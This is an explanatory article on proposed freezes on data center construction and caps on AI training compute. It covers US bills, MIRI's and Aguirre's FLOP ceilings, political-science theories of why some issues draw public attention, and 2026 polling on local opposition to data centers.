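# Public support for data center construction freezes and for caps on AI training compute

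## What are a construction freeze and a compute cap?

A construction freeze on data centers and a cap on AI training compute are two proposed ways to slow the development of artificial intelligence. A construction freeze, or moratorium, is a legal halt, usually temporary, to building or expanding data centers in a town, state or country. A compute cap is a legal limit on how much calculation a developer may use to train an AI model. Companies train and run their models on specialized chips. A freeze limits how many more of these chips they can install, while a cap forbids using them for very large training runs without limiting their number.

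The term "AI pause" is broader than "construction freeze" or "compute cap". It covers any halt to the development of more capable AI, whatever the legal means. One bill now before the US Congress, for example, would impose a pause by banning systems with certain abilities. American towns and counties have already adopted construction freezes, and a bill for a national freeze has been pending in the Senate since March 2026, but no country or state appears to have enacted a compute cap.

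### Megawatts and FLOP

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers, together with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. The computers stand in tall metal frames called racks. Data centers do much work unrelated to AI, such as storing email, bank records, films and company websites. The chips in AI data centers draw far more electricity per rack than ordinary servers and give off correspondingly more heat, so operators often cool them with piped liquid instead of air. A site's size is usually measured by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts. Twenty megawatts is roughly the average consumption of 16,000 American homes.

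A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. For weeks or months, many chips process large amounts of text, images or practice tasks and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The finished model also needs chips every time someone uses it. Engineers call this inference, and it can happen in the same building on the same machines.

Developers and regulators count the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step such as an addition. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten: 10^26 FLOP is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and 10^27 is ten times as much. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite an estimate that the compute behind the top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, which works out at about four and a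 half times a year. (The paper argues for a global cap, and one of its eight authors belongs to the campaign group PauseAI.)

FLOP measures a total amount of computation, like the distance a car has covered. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. A site's power supply, in megawatts, limits its computing speed because it sets how many chips can run there at once. It does not fix the size of a training run, since a small site can complete a large run if the operator is willing to wait.

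### The national freeze in Congress

Sen. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on March 25, 2026. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York joined him in announcing it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The bill is short, and most of its effect comes from a definition and a list of conditions.

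An "artificial intelligence data center" under the bill is a set of buildings and equipment on one site, or on connected sites, under common ownership or control. Such a site counts if it meets either of two tests:

- It serves for developing or operating AI models "at scale". The bill does not define the phrase, and this test has no minimum size.
- It has a power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, and its design either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or uses liquid cooling that reaches individual components or submerges them.

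The power test does not depend on what the machines compute, so a scientific supercomputer of that size and density would seem to count even if nobody trained an AI model on it. Presumably the drafters wanted a test that an inspector could apply from an electrical plan, without finding out what the tenant does with the servers.

From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building a covered data center or upgrading an existing one. The bill does not define "upgrading", though the industry replaces its chips every few years. If replacing old chips with new ones counts as an upgrade, the freeze would keep the country's AI hardware close to its present state, but computing power at existing sites could keep rising if it counts as ordinary maintenance. Either way, sites already in operation would stay open, and their operators could still train models of any size.

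The freeze would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met several conditions. The laws would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release. They would also have to ensure that workers benefit from the economic gains of AI and robotics, through policies that prevent job displacement and share some of the companies' wealth. Data centers built afterwards could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the climate or the environment, or receive government subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and the affected communities would need to have the power to approve or reject them. Finally, one of the laws would have to expressly end the freeze.

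The last requirement, a termination clause, probably matters more than the others because it is easy to check whether a law contains one. People could argue for years over whether a statute "ensures" that workers benefit from AI. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium by ordinary legislation without meeting any of the conditions.

To enforce the bill, the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance, but the text sets no fine or prison term. The secretary would also publish quarterly reports on every AI data center. The bill lists eleven items that each report must include, including water and energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and the number of jobs. None of the items covers what the site computes, such as training runs or FLOP.

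The bill would also require the Commerce Department to ban certain exports to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American freeze. The ban would cover chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers, or for training and deploying AI at scale. It is evidently meant to keep construction from moving overseas, but it would apply to close allies as well as rivals until they passed similar laws.

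Local concerns about electricity and water are prominent in the bill's conditions and reporting rules, but hardly appear in its stated reasons. The first ten findings in the U.S. Senate text are about leading figures in technology and business. Six concern AI taking over human work, and three concern surveillance, the chance of human extinction, and the size and speed of the coming change. Only the tenth, on Mark Zuckerberg's data center in Louisiana, mentions electricity. The official title describes a halt that lasts until Congress protects the public "from the dangers of artificial intelligence". So the freeze is largely a source of leverage, withholding something the industry badly wants until Congress regulates AI itself.

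### Proposals to limit training

The same findings quote "Pause Giant AI Experiments", a March 2023 open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did so. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop.

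The letter's wording would have been hard to use as a legal standard. OpenAI had not published how much compute went into GPT-4 (outside estimates later settled around 2 × 10^25 FLOP), and "more powerful" could refer to either the size of the training run or the abilities of the resulting model. Later proposals used a numerical threshold instead of naming a model.

The lower of the two best-known ceilings comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley that has long warned of extinction from AI. Its draft international agreement of November 2025, written for a coalition led by the United States and China, would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be allowed under monitoring, and further training of an existing model would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. The 10^24 ceiling is about a twentieth of the estimated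 training compute of GPT-4, so it is much stricter than a pause at the present level. Companies could keep using existing models but could not legally repeat the largest training runs of 2023.

Earlier in 2025, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed much higher caps of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. No publicly known training run had reached 10^27 FLOP at the time. The speed cap is meant to address the risk that a system might become dangerous by running very fast or in many copies, even if its training used relatively little compute.

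The two training ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, so two people who both favor "a compute cap" may want very different things. MIRI's ceiling would push the industry back by several years, while Aguirre's would have let it grow for a while and then stopped it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues list eleven mechanisms for enforcing the two ceilings, most of them from earlier work at MIRI. Some would be built into the chips, which could enforce a FLOP limit, require a license to run, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. Others would track chips from the factory to the buyer, using a global registry and identity checks on customers. The rest are controls on exports and production. The researchers acknowledge that not all of these mechanisms are ready for use and that the hardware changes are the least ready.

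### Caps and thresholds

Several laws and bills contain FLOP figures, nearly all of which are compute thresholds rather than caps. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a developer must report, test or publish something. It does not by itself forbid anything. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must do extra testing and reporting. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

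A compute threshold can trigger strict rules without being a cap. The proposed US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, summarized in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing program. Developers who did not comply could not deploy the model, even as a free download, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers who complied could still train a model with 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP, which a cap at 10^26 would prohibit.

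The nearest thing to an exception is SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which California state senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026. It has not become law. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that endorses the bill, reports that it contains "proportional compute limits on AI R&D", a required delay before companies may use new models for AI research, and possibly absolute limits on capabilities, which the government could change over time. The word "proportional" suggests a limit on the share of a company's compute that goes to research, rather than a ceiling on any single run.

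Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a cap or threshold set at a fixed number of FLOP allows more and more capable models over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect any fixed threshold to go out of date soon, and suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly, lowering it whenever a model matches the previous state of the art with less compute. The EU law already lets the European Commission update its threshold without a full vote of Parliament. Such a power would be greater under a cap than under a reporting rule, because lowering a cap makes some previously legal training illegal.

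### Bills that target capability

The most sweeping proposal of 2026 seems not to use FLOP at all. On September 3, Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they said would permanently ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced AI development (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They unveiled the bill (S. 5493) on September 23. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules, and that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment.

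Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people, so including AI that only matches them makes this definition broader. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

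The introduced text goes further than the summary. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system that shows even one of six "precursor" characteristics, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Reason is a libertarian magazine and opposes the bill, but its main objection, that the ban would cover systems already in use, looks sound on the quoted wording. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can do both of those things.

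The sponsors' summary contains no compute figure, and the definitions that Reason quotes from the introduced text are all about abilities. The full bill could still use a FLOP number, for instance to define the "advanced" development that the temporary pause covers, since the summary doesn't define it.

A ban based on capability targets what people actually fear, and it does not become outdated when training becomes more efficient. But developers often cannot know what a model will be able to do until training ends, whereas they can calculate a planned run's FLOP in advance. This is much of Al Ramiah and colleagues' case for using compute. They admit that compute is an indirect measure of danger, but prefer it because it is objective and lets a government intervene before the model exists.

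A bipartisan proposal would leave the choice of measure to officials. On November 19, 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from the leading developers, with civil penalties for violations. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could pass stronger rules.

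A fuller discussion draft followed within two weeks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, single out a clause on the pace of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to building frontier models, the most advanced ones. Compute is the most obvious such input, so the office could presumably use this clause to cap it. The office could also choose some other limit, or none, since Congress would not set a number itself. Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the draft's biggest problem because the emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

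### The same run on two sites

A limit in megawatts corresponds only loosely to a limit in FLOP, as the arithmetic for one chip shows. Nvidia's H100, which was announced in 2022 and still runs in many data centers, does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the servers, network and cooling.

A 100-megawatt site can power about 71,000 such chips, which together perform about 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 3.5 million seconds, or about 40 days. A 20-megawatt site can power a fifth as many chips and needs about 200 days for the same run. Both sites use the same amount of electricity for the run, about 97 gigawatt-hours.

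| Size of run | Where the number comes from | Time at 20 MW | Time at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement | 2 days | 10 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 20 days | 4 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | Threshold in S. 2938 | 200 days | 40 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre's ceiling | 5½ years | 13 months |

The times in the table assume that the whole site works on one run without interruption, so real runs would probably take longer. But newer chips do more computation per watt, and a chip that did twice as much per watt would halve every time. A fixed limit in megawatts therefore allows more computation as chips improve, much as a fixed limit in FLOP allows more capable models as training methods improve.

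In a few days, a 20-megawatt site, just small enough to escape the power test in the Moratorium Act, could finish a training run that MIRI's agreement forbids. The same site would need five and a half years to reach Aguirre's ceiling, which is longer than anyone spends on one model. A freeze therefore limits training somewhat, by making the largest runs slow. This limit is soft, though, and depends on how much capacity companies had already built when the freeze began, since a developer with several existing sites may be able to divide a run among them.

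A neighbor can see the buildings, the substation and the cooling equipment, and may hear the fans. But either site would look much the same whether its chips were doing one training run of 10^26 FLOP, ten runs of 10^25 FLOP that each stayed below a cap, or no training at all, only answering chatbot users' questions. An inspector would need the operator's computing records to tell these apart, and Al Ramiah and colleagues include reviews of such logs among the checks that a cap would need.

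## Why is a building easier to oppose than a training run?

Political scientists have several theories about why some policies become popular causes while others interest only specialists. They developed these theories for subjects such as desegregation, New Deal jobs and clean air, long before anyone proposed limits on AI. Most of them imply that a construction freeze should get more ordinary people involved than a compute cap. They give much less reason to expect a freeze to poll better.

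### Easy and hard issues

*The Two Faces of Issue Voting* (Carmines and Stimson, 1980) examined whether people who vote on policy issues are better informed than other voters. It proposed that people respond to "easy" issues from the gut, without needing political knowledge, while "hard" issues require them to compare the candidates' plans and judge which would work. It used desegregation as the easy issue and the Vietnam War as the hard one. As predicted, people who voted on the easy issue were no more sophisticated than people who did not vote on issues.

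*“Easy Issues” in American Politics* (Cizmar, 2011), a dissertation that tests Carmines and Stimson's theory, lists their three criteria for an easy issue. The issue is symbolic rather than technical, concerns the ends of policy more than the means, and has long been on the political agenda.

A compute cap fails all three tests. It is a technical number, it is a means of preventing something else, and hardly anyone outside the field discussed it before 2023. A construction freeze clearly does better only on the first test, because people can picture a halt to building, and a data center can stand for an industry they dislike. But a freeze is also a means (in the Moratorium Act, of getting Congress to regulate AI), and data centers have been a national political issue for only a few years. Grievances about power bills, water, farmland, noise and tax breaks for large companies are much older.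 Residents can apply opinions they formed years ago to a new site, but they have no such opinions to apply to 10^26 FLOP and will probably take their view from a politician or commentator they already trust.

People may find it easier to form an opinion on the aim of a cap than on the cap itself. "Stop building smarter machines" is a goal, and novels and films have shown the public dangerous machines for a century. Someone could therefore have a firm view on an AI pause but none on a FLOP limit that would bring it about.

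### What a resident can trace

*Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects* (Hamel 2024) describes the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold's two conditions for voters to reward or punish politicians for a policy, from *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). The policy's effect must be visible, so that people notice it in daily life, as they notice losing a job or paying a new tax. It must also be traceable, meaning that people see government as the cause and can attribute the decision to particular officials or a party. The longer the chain of causes between the decision and the effect, the fewer people will connect the two.

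The table applies these conditions to a typical American data center project and to a training run.

| | Building a data center | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
| What a resident can notice | Rezoning signs, trucks, a substation, fan noise | Nothing that differs from the site's ordinary work |
| Who decides today | In many cases an elected town or county board | Company executives |
| Where a resident can act | Zoning hearing, local election, utility rate case, air permit, in some states a petition for a referendum | Letters to Congress, or comments on an agency's draft rule once a law exists |
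| How a breach of the limit would come to light | Anyone can photograph construction and ask whether it has a permit | Through computing logs, a whistleblower or the developer's own report |

A zoning vote comes close to what Arnold described. Board members vote by name, on a known date, on a site that people at the meeting can drive past, and those people can vote against them at the next election. In November 2026, some voters decided on data centers directly. But some projects don't go through a hearing. If the land is already zoned for industry, the developer may need only a building permit from county staff, and neighbors may first learn of the project when construction starts.

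Higher electricity bills are harder to trace to an official than a zoning vote is. A household's bill has no line for data centers. Before a new site raises bills, the utility forecasts demand, spends money on lines and power plants, and goes through a rate case, and the state commission decides how to divide the costs among types of customer. Storms, fuel prices and aging equipment also push up bills. A ratepayer 40 miles from the site can see the increase but needs help to connect it to the site, let alone to an official. In most states an official consumer advocate argues for households in rate cases, and a local newspaper or a candidate may explain the connection to the public.

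Harm from a training run is even harder to trace to its source. A worker who loses a job to a chatbot may know which company sells it, but not which run produced the model or whether a cap would have forbidden that run. The run may have happened in another state, and the county that hosted it may not know about it. Supporters of a low cap worry most about catastrophe, which has no effects on daily life that people could notice beforehand. American agencies generally have to take comments on new rules, so a cap would at least create a public decision where none exists now, though residents would be commenting on a compute limit written as an exponent.

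Violations of a construction freeze are easier to detect than violations of a compute cap only when they involve new buildings. A neighbor can't see a forbidden upgrade inside a finished data center, just as they can't see a training run.

Hamel tested how much traceability matters to voters by comparing two job programs of the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration (WPA) hired people and paid them with government checks. The Public Works Administration (PWA) gave money to private contractors, who did the hiring, so a worker's paycheck came from a construction firm. Increasing a county's WPA spending from the 10th to the 90th percentile raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.5 percentage points. PWA spending had no detectable effect.

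That is good evidence for Arnold's idea, though the effect is small and concerns jobs rather than nuisances. Hamel also cites a conflicting result by other researchers. Governors who introduced a tax credit for low-paid workers gained votes, even though most recipients of such credits do not realize the money comes from government.

Politicians may care more than voters do about traceability, which is whether voters can link a policy to its effects. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives*, a preprint, tests Arnold's claim with survey experiments. Legislators' preferences depended on traceability, but prospective voters were indifferent to it. If the same holds for AI, the difference between a building and a training run should affect how county boards and members of Congress behave much more than it affects poll results.

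### Who has a reason to organize

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that shared interests often go undefended. In a large group, as Olson (2008), in *collective action*, explains, each member gets the benefit whether or not they help to win it, and no single member's effort is enough to secure it. Small groups have less of this problem. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, later sorted regulation by who pays for it and who gains. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, summarizes Wilson's four types:

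- Majoritarian politics, when both costs and benefits spread widely.
- Interest-group politics, when both fall on small, identifiable groups.
- Client politics, when a small group gains and everyone pays a little.
- Entrepreneurial politics, when a small group pays and everyone gains a little.

A local freeze is mostly interest-group politics. A few hundred households near the site may have a lot at stake, such as their home values or their sleep, and many of them already know each other. The developer also has a lot at stake, so both sides organize and either can win.

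A compute cap fits Wilson's entrepreneurial type. Its costs would fall on perhaps a dozen companies with lobbyists, and its benefits, if the danger is real, would go to everyone, including people not yet born. By Olson's reasoning, almost none of those beneficiaries has a reason to spend an evening supporting it. DeLong, citing the legal scholar Peter Schuck, notes a weakness in Wilson's scheme, which is that often nobody knows in advance how the costs and benefits will fall. AI companies know quite well what they would lose under a cap, but a given person cannot tell whether it might spare them a disaster or deny them a cure that a larger model would have found.

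A national freeze, however, would have more opponents than a cap. Besides technology companies, it would hurt construction workers, landowners with pending sales, equipment suppliers and counties that count on the tax revenue. These groups are spread over many congressional districts, and they could identify the freeze as the cause of their losses as easily as neighbors can identify a data center as the source of noise. The organized opponents of a cap would mostly be AI developers and chipmakers.

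Olson's logic also predicts that environmental groups should barely exist. For that reason, Melnick calls the theory "seriously incomplete" in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, a 1998 essay on the politics of clean air. Members pay dues because they believe in the cause. The groups' influence in Congress rests on what Arnold called inattentive publics, the millions of people who hold an opinion but don't follow the details. An instigator has to rouse them. Melnick's example, from Arnold, is the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who never organized consumers but labeled votes in Congress as for or against them. Environmental groups copied the method with a list of the worst legislators, the "Dirty Dozen". The same method could work for a cap on training compute, since voters would not have to understand FLOP if they trusted whoever labeled the vote.

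Public attention matters even more in Pepper Culpepper's studies of company takeover rules in Europe and Japan. *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper 2010) found that the more the public cares about an issue, the less business organizations can shape its rules to their liking. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) gives part of the reason. When the public pays little attention to a question, officials refer it to a committee of experts, companies supply many of the experts, and nobody outside is watching. The less wealthy side wins mainly when it gets the press interested.

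Much of a compute cap would be decided out of public view, including how to count FLOP, whether further training of an old model starts a new count, and which research is exempt. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the limit, and Culpepper expects business to do well in bodies of that kind. A freeze also has some details that attract little attention, such as the meaning of "upgrading", but the main decision is made in public.

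### Cases that do not fit

Technical content does not necessarily keep the public out of a debate, since several technical rules have become mass causes. Cizmar opens with the fight over the gold standard in 1896, when indebted farmers wanted the government to coin silver as well as gold. Monetary policy is highly technical, yet the issue dominated a presidential election and changed which voters supported each party. Farmers knew without studying monetary theory that crop prices were falling while their debts were not. Air quality rules limit gases that people mostly cannot see, in units that few could name, yet by 1989 about 70% of Americans agreed that environmental standards could not be too high, whatever the cost, according to polling that Melnick cites. The Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s won wide support for halting weapons that few people had ever seen.

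Each of these causes was tied to something simple: debt, dirty air, war. Carmines and Stimson themselves allowed that every issue has simple and complex sides and that the simple side may come to dominate. Cizmar goes further, arguing that political debate makes issues easy, within limits. On that view, a compute cap is a hard issue today because no prominent politician has yet tied it to something people already feel, most obviously job losses.

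Tying AI training to broader values may divide the public. *Hard Issues, Core Values and Vertical Constraint* (1993) examined opinion on nuclear power, another complex subject that activists and the media had linked to such values. The public came to understand nuclear power in those terms, but the people who followed politics most closely were the most divided by their values.

Visibility cannot be the whole explanation. Loudoun County in Virginia acquired the world's densest cluster of data centers during the 2000s and 2010s, with far less opposition than much smaller proposals met in 2026. Those earlier buildings were no harder to see, but they were individually smaller, needed less power and went up before the arrival of AI.

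An experiment at the University of Virginia suggests that opposition to data centers has a good deal to do with AI itself. Researchers asked people about data centers, distribution warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. According to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people judged the other three kinds of facility on their merits, but their answers about data centers reflected their opinion of the AI industry. Visibility alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since a landfill is at least as noticeable as a data center. If the finding holds up, a building matters politically because it gives people somewhere to act on a view of AI that they already have.

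Other survey results support the opposite reading, that many people back a freeze for reasons unrelated to AI. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports on a July 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters by Third Way, a center-left think tank. Among people who use AI every day, 55% viewed it favorably, but half of all daily users viewed data centers unfavorably. Some daily users must therefore like AI but dislike data centers, and a compute cap would not address their objection. Both kinds of opponent probably exist in large numbers, and counting opponents at a zoning hearing doesn't reveal how many are of each kind.

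The same survey provides the strongest evidence that visible measures aren't always more popular. Safety standards for the most powerful AI models had 84% support, including 58% who supported them strongly. A pause on data center construction until AI rules are in place had 65% support, which put it among the three least popular proposals tested. But "safety standards" describes a goal without specifying a limit or a downside, and the 84% may include people who would reject a cap on training. The comparison still shows that an abstract measure can be very popular.

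Obscurity can even help a technical rule. Few Europeans have heard of the AI Act's compute threshold, so a populist campaign would have little to attack. Culpepper (2021) notes that strong Danish labor unions, as well as companies, have used quiet politics to their advantage. A cap with committed supporters inside government might likewise last for years without a public following. The drawback is that the companies a rule restricts still know about it when voters don't.

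Melnick describes an old account in which public anger usually produces a regulator, the anger fades, and the regulator then accommodates the industry. American environmental laws of the 1970s largely escaped this pattern, partly because they set strict deadlines and let citizens sue. But a right to sue over illegal training would be of little use unless the public could see records of who trained what.

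### Predictions to check

People should oppose a data center more if it is closer to them. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Arnold*, Arnold counts proximity among four things that make citizens notice a policy, along with the size of the effect, its timing and the presence of an instigator. A poll can test this by asking about data centers in general and then about one in the respondent's own area. If the answers hardly differ, the Virginia researchers are probably right that people are judging AI.

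Questions that describe a procedure should get weaker support than questions that describe a halt or a danger. The Third Way result counts against this prediction, but the poll question didn't name a procedure. A better test would be to ask whether developers should have to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and to measure total support, strong support and the share of "don't know" answers. Cizmar uses that share as a sign of how hard an issue is.

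If the theories are right, technical limits should also have low salience, with few people bringing them up unprompted or changing their vote over them, even where a majority approves. Data centers should be more salient, but the national evidence for that is thin so far. In Whittaker's survey, concern about data centers and concern about the pace of AI both ranked in the bottom half of the list. The difference in salience should be much larger in counties where a developer has applied to build a data center.

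## How many people oppose data centers, and on what grounds?

In most American polls since March 2026, between half and three-quarters of people opposed a data center near their home, and between half and two-thirds backed a temporary halt to construction. The ranges are wide partly because pollsters asked about three different things: a site near the respondent's home, a statewide freeze, and a national freeze. One person can answer these questions differently. Some people want the country to build data centers but not next to their child's school, while others would accept one nearby but want all construction to stop until Congress writes rules.

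### A data center near home

Gallup (2026) first asked about local data centers in a telephone survey of 1,000 adults between March 2 and 18. Interviewers asked whether people would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI technology in the US. Seventy-one percent opposed it, including 48% who strongly opposed it, and 27% favored it. The margin of error was four percentage points.

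The same people answered a matching question about nuclear plants, and only 53% opposed one in their area. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that opposition to a nuclear plant has never passed 63% since the question began in 2001. Men and women differed far more on nuclear plants than on data centers. Sixty-seven percent of women and 38% of men opposed a nuclear plant, compared with 76% and 68% for a data center. Most Republicans also opposed a data center (63%), but fewer than half opposed a nuclear plant (43%).

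Pollsters who have asked the same question more than once all found a steep rise in opposition. In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), published in late October, half of Americans opposed data centers within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* reports that 63% of 1,100 likely voters polled on July 19 and 20 opposed sites in or near their community, up from 42% in December 2025. Support fell only from 33% to 27% over those seven months, so most of the new opponents had probably been neutral.

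Over a longer period, supporters changed their minds too. In March 2025, 51% of registered voters supported building data centers in their area and 26% opposed it, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). By April 2026, about 25% supported it and 65% opposed it.

The climate and energy news site Heatmap commissions regular polls of registered voters. In these polls, opposition to nearby data centers rose from 42% in August 2025 to 71% in May 2026, according to TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*. It stood at 75% in mid-August 2026 (TechRadar, 2026), so the rise may have slowed since the spring.

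About two-thirds of the opponents in Gallup's poll were strongly opposed, while only 7% of all respondents were strongly in favor. Yet in June, CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported that few people claim to know much about the subject. Carmines and Stimson would expect this combination of strong feeling and little knowledge on an easy issue.

### A halt in one state or nationwide

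A majority of registered voters support a national halt to new data centers, according to Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium*. The poll reached 4,118 people by text message between May 15 and 28, 2026. Democrats backed the halt by 66% to 19%, independents by 58% to 21% and Republicans by 55% to 28%, which suggests about 60% support overall. Respondents were just as likely to support a halt in their own state.

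In the same month, Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm, surveyed 6,872 registered voters about a moratorium through online panels. Forty-nine percent supported one and 16% opposed it, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*. Another 27% took neither side and 8% did not know. Milltown advises leading AI laboratories and technology startups, and in *Behind the Backlash* (2026) it promises readers the messages "most likely to move public opinion". It therefore has a commercial interest in describing the opposition as something that good communication can fix, but no obvious interest in exaggerating support for a freeze.

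The clearest state result comes from Wisconsin. *Marquette Law Poll finds Crowley leading Tiffany among likely voters* (Marquette Law School Poll, 2026) reports that 67% of registered voters surveyed between August 12 and 20 favored "a ban on data center construction for at least a year", while 33% opposed it. The question didn't name a place, but respondents presumably had Wisconsin in mind because it was a state survey. Only a random half of the sample, about 445 people, answered it, and the margin of error for such questions is 5.7 points (Marquette Law School Poll, 2026). Among Democrats, 83% favored the ban. Republicans split 53% to 46%, which is close to a tie in a group that small.

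Several other state polls gave similar results. VanderHart (2026) reported in August that two-thirds of Oregon voters would temporarily block new AI data centers. In April, 65% of New Jersey voters favored a moratorium until the state builds more power plants, and 32% opposed it (Friedman, 2026, *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers, poll finds*). The International Union of Operating Engineers, a construction workers' union, sponsored that poll. Support was lower on Long Island, where nearly half of residents backed a one-year pause on large data centers (Clukey, 2026, *Long Islanders support data center moratorium, poll reveals*).

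The parties have moved apart as opposition has grown. In October 2025, 53% of Wisconsin Republicans and 56% of Democrats told the Marquette Law School Poll that the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits. By August 2026, the figures were 64% and 94%. The October question also mentioned that Microsoft had dropped a project after local opposition, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. In July, Long and Blaeser (2026) described the same polarization nationally in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*.

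Only 5% of the Wisconsin voters called data centers their most important issue, and another 7% ranked them second. Inflation and the cost of living came first for 43%.

### How distance changes the answer

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), a review of the year's polls and local votes, cites an October 2026 Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters. Voters split 40% to 40% on building data centers nationally, but 52% opposed building them in New Jersey and 65% opposed building them in their own town.

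All three figures come from one survey, so differences in sample or timing can't explain the 25-point gap. If 65 of every 100 voters oppose a data center in their town and 40 oppose building them nationally, at least 25, or 38% of the local opponents, must oppose the local site but not the national buildout. Depending on which question it cited, a newspaper could accurately report that New Jersey voters are evenly divided on data centers or that nearly two-thirds oppose them. The 65% figure is more relevant to a town council, and the 40% figure to a senator considering a national freeze.

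Another New Jersey poll from the same month shows a smaller effect of distance. Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh the Benefits* (2026) puts opposition at 72% for a data center in the respondent's town, 64% for one in a neighboring county and 62% for one in the state generally. Most of the drop is between the respondent's town and a neighboring county. The two polls covered the same state in the same month but differ by ten points on data centers in New Jersey, so polling methods can evidently affect results almost as much as distance does.

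Distance explains much less of the rise in opposition. In March 2025, 14% of voters polled by Change Research opposed building data centers nationally, 26% opposed it in their local area and 40% opposed it on property near their home. By April 2026 the figures were 53%, 65% and 73% or 74%. Opposition rose by 39 points both nationally and locally, and by 33 or 34 points near home, so the increase can't come mainly from people objecting to construction near their own homes. In August, six in ten likely voters in Pennsylvania also did not want the US to build AI data centers, according to The Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026).

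### Neutral answers, temporary halts and who takes part

Polls that offer a neutral answer record fewer opponents. Gallup offered none, and almost everyone took a side. An August survey by Public First, a consulting group, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, found 46% opposed to a data center in their community and 26% in favor, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026). Opposition was lower than the 71% Gallup found, but more than a quarter of respondents took neither side, and data centers still came last among ten kinds of project.

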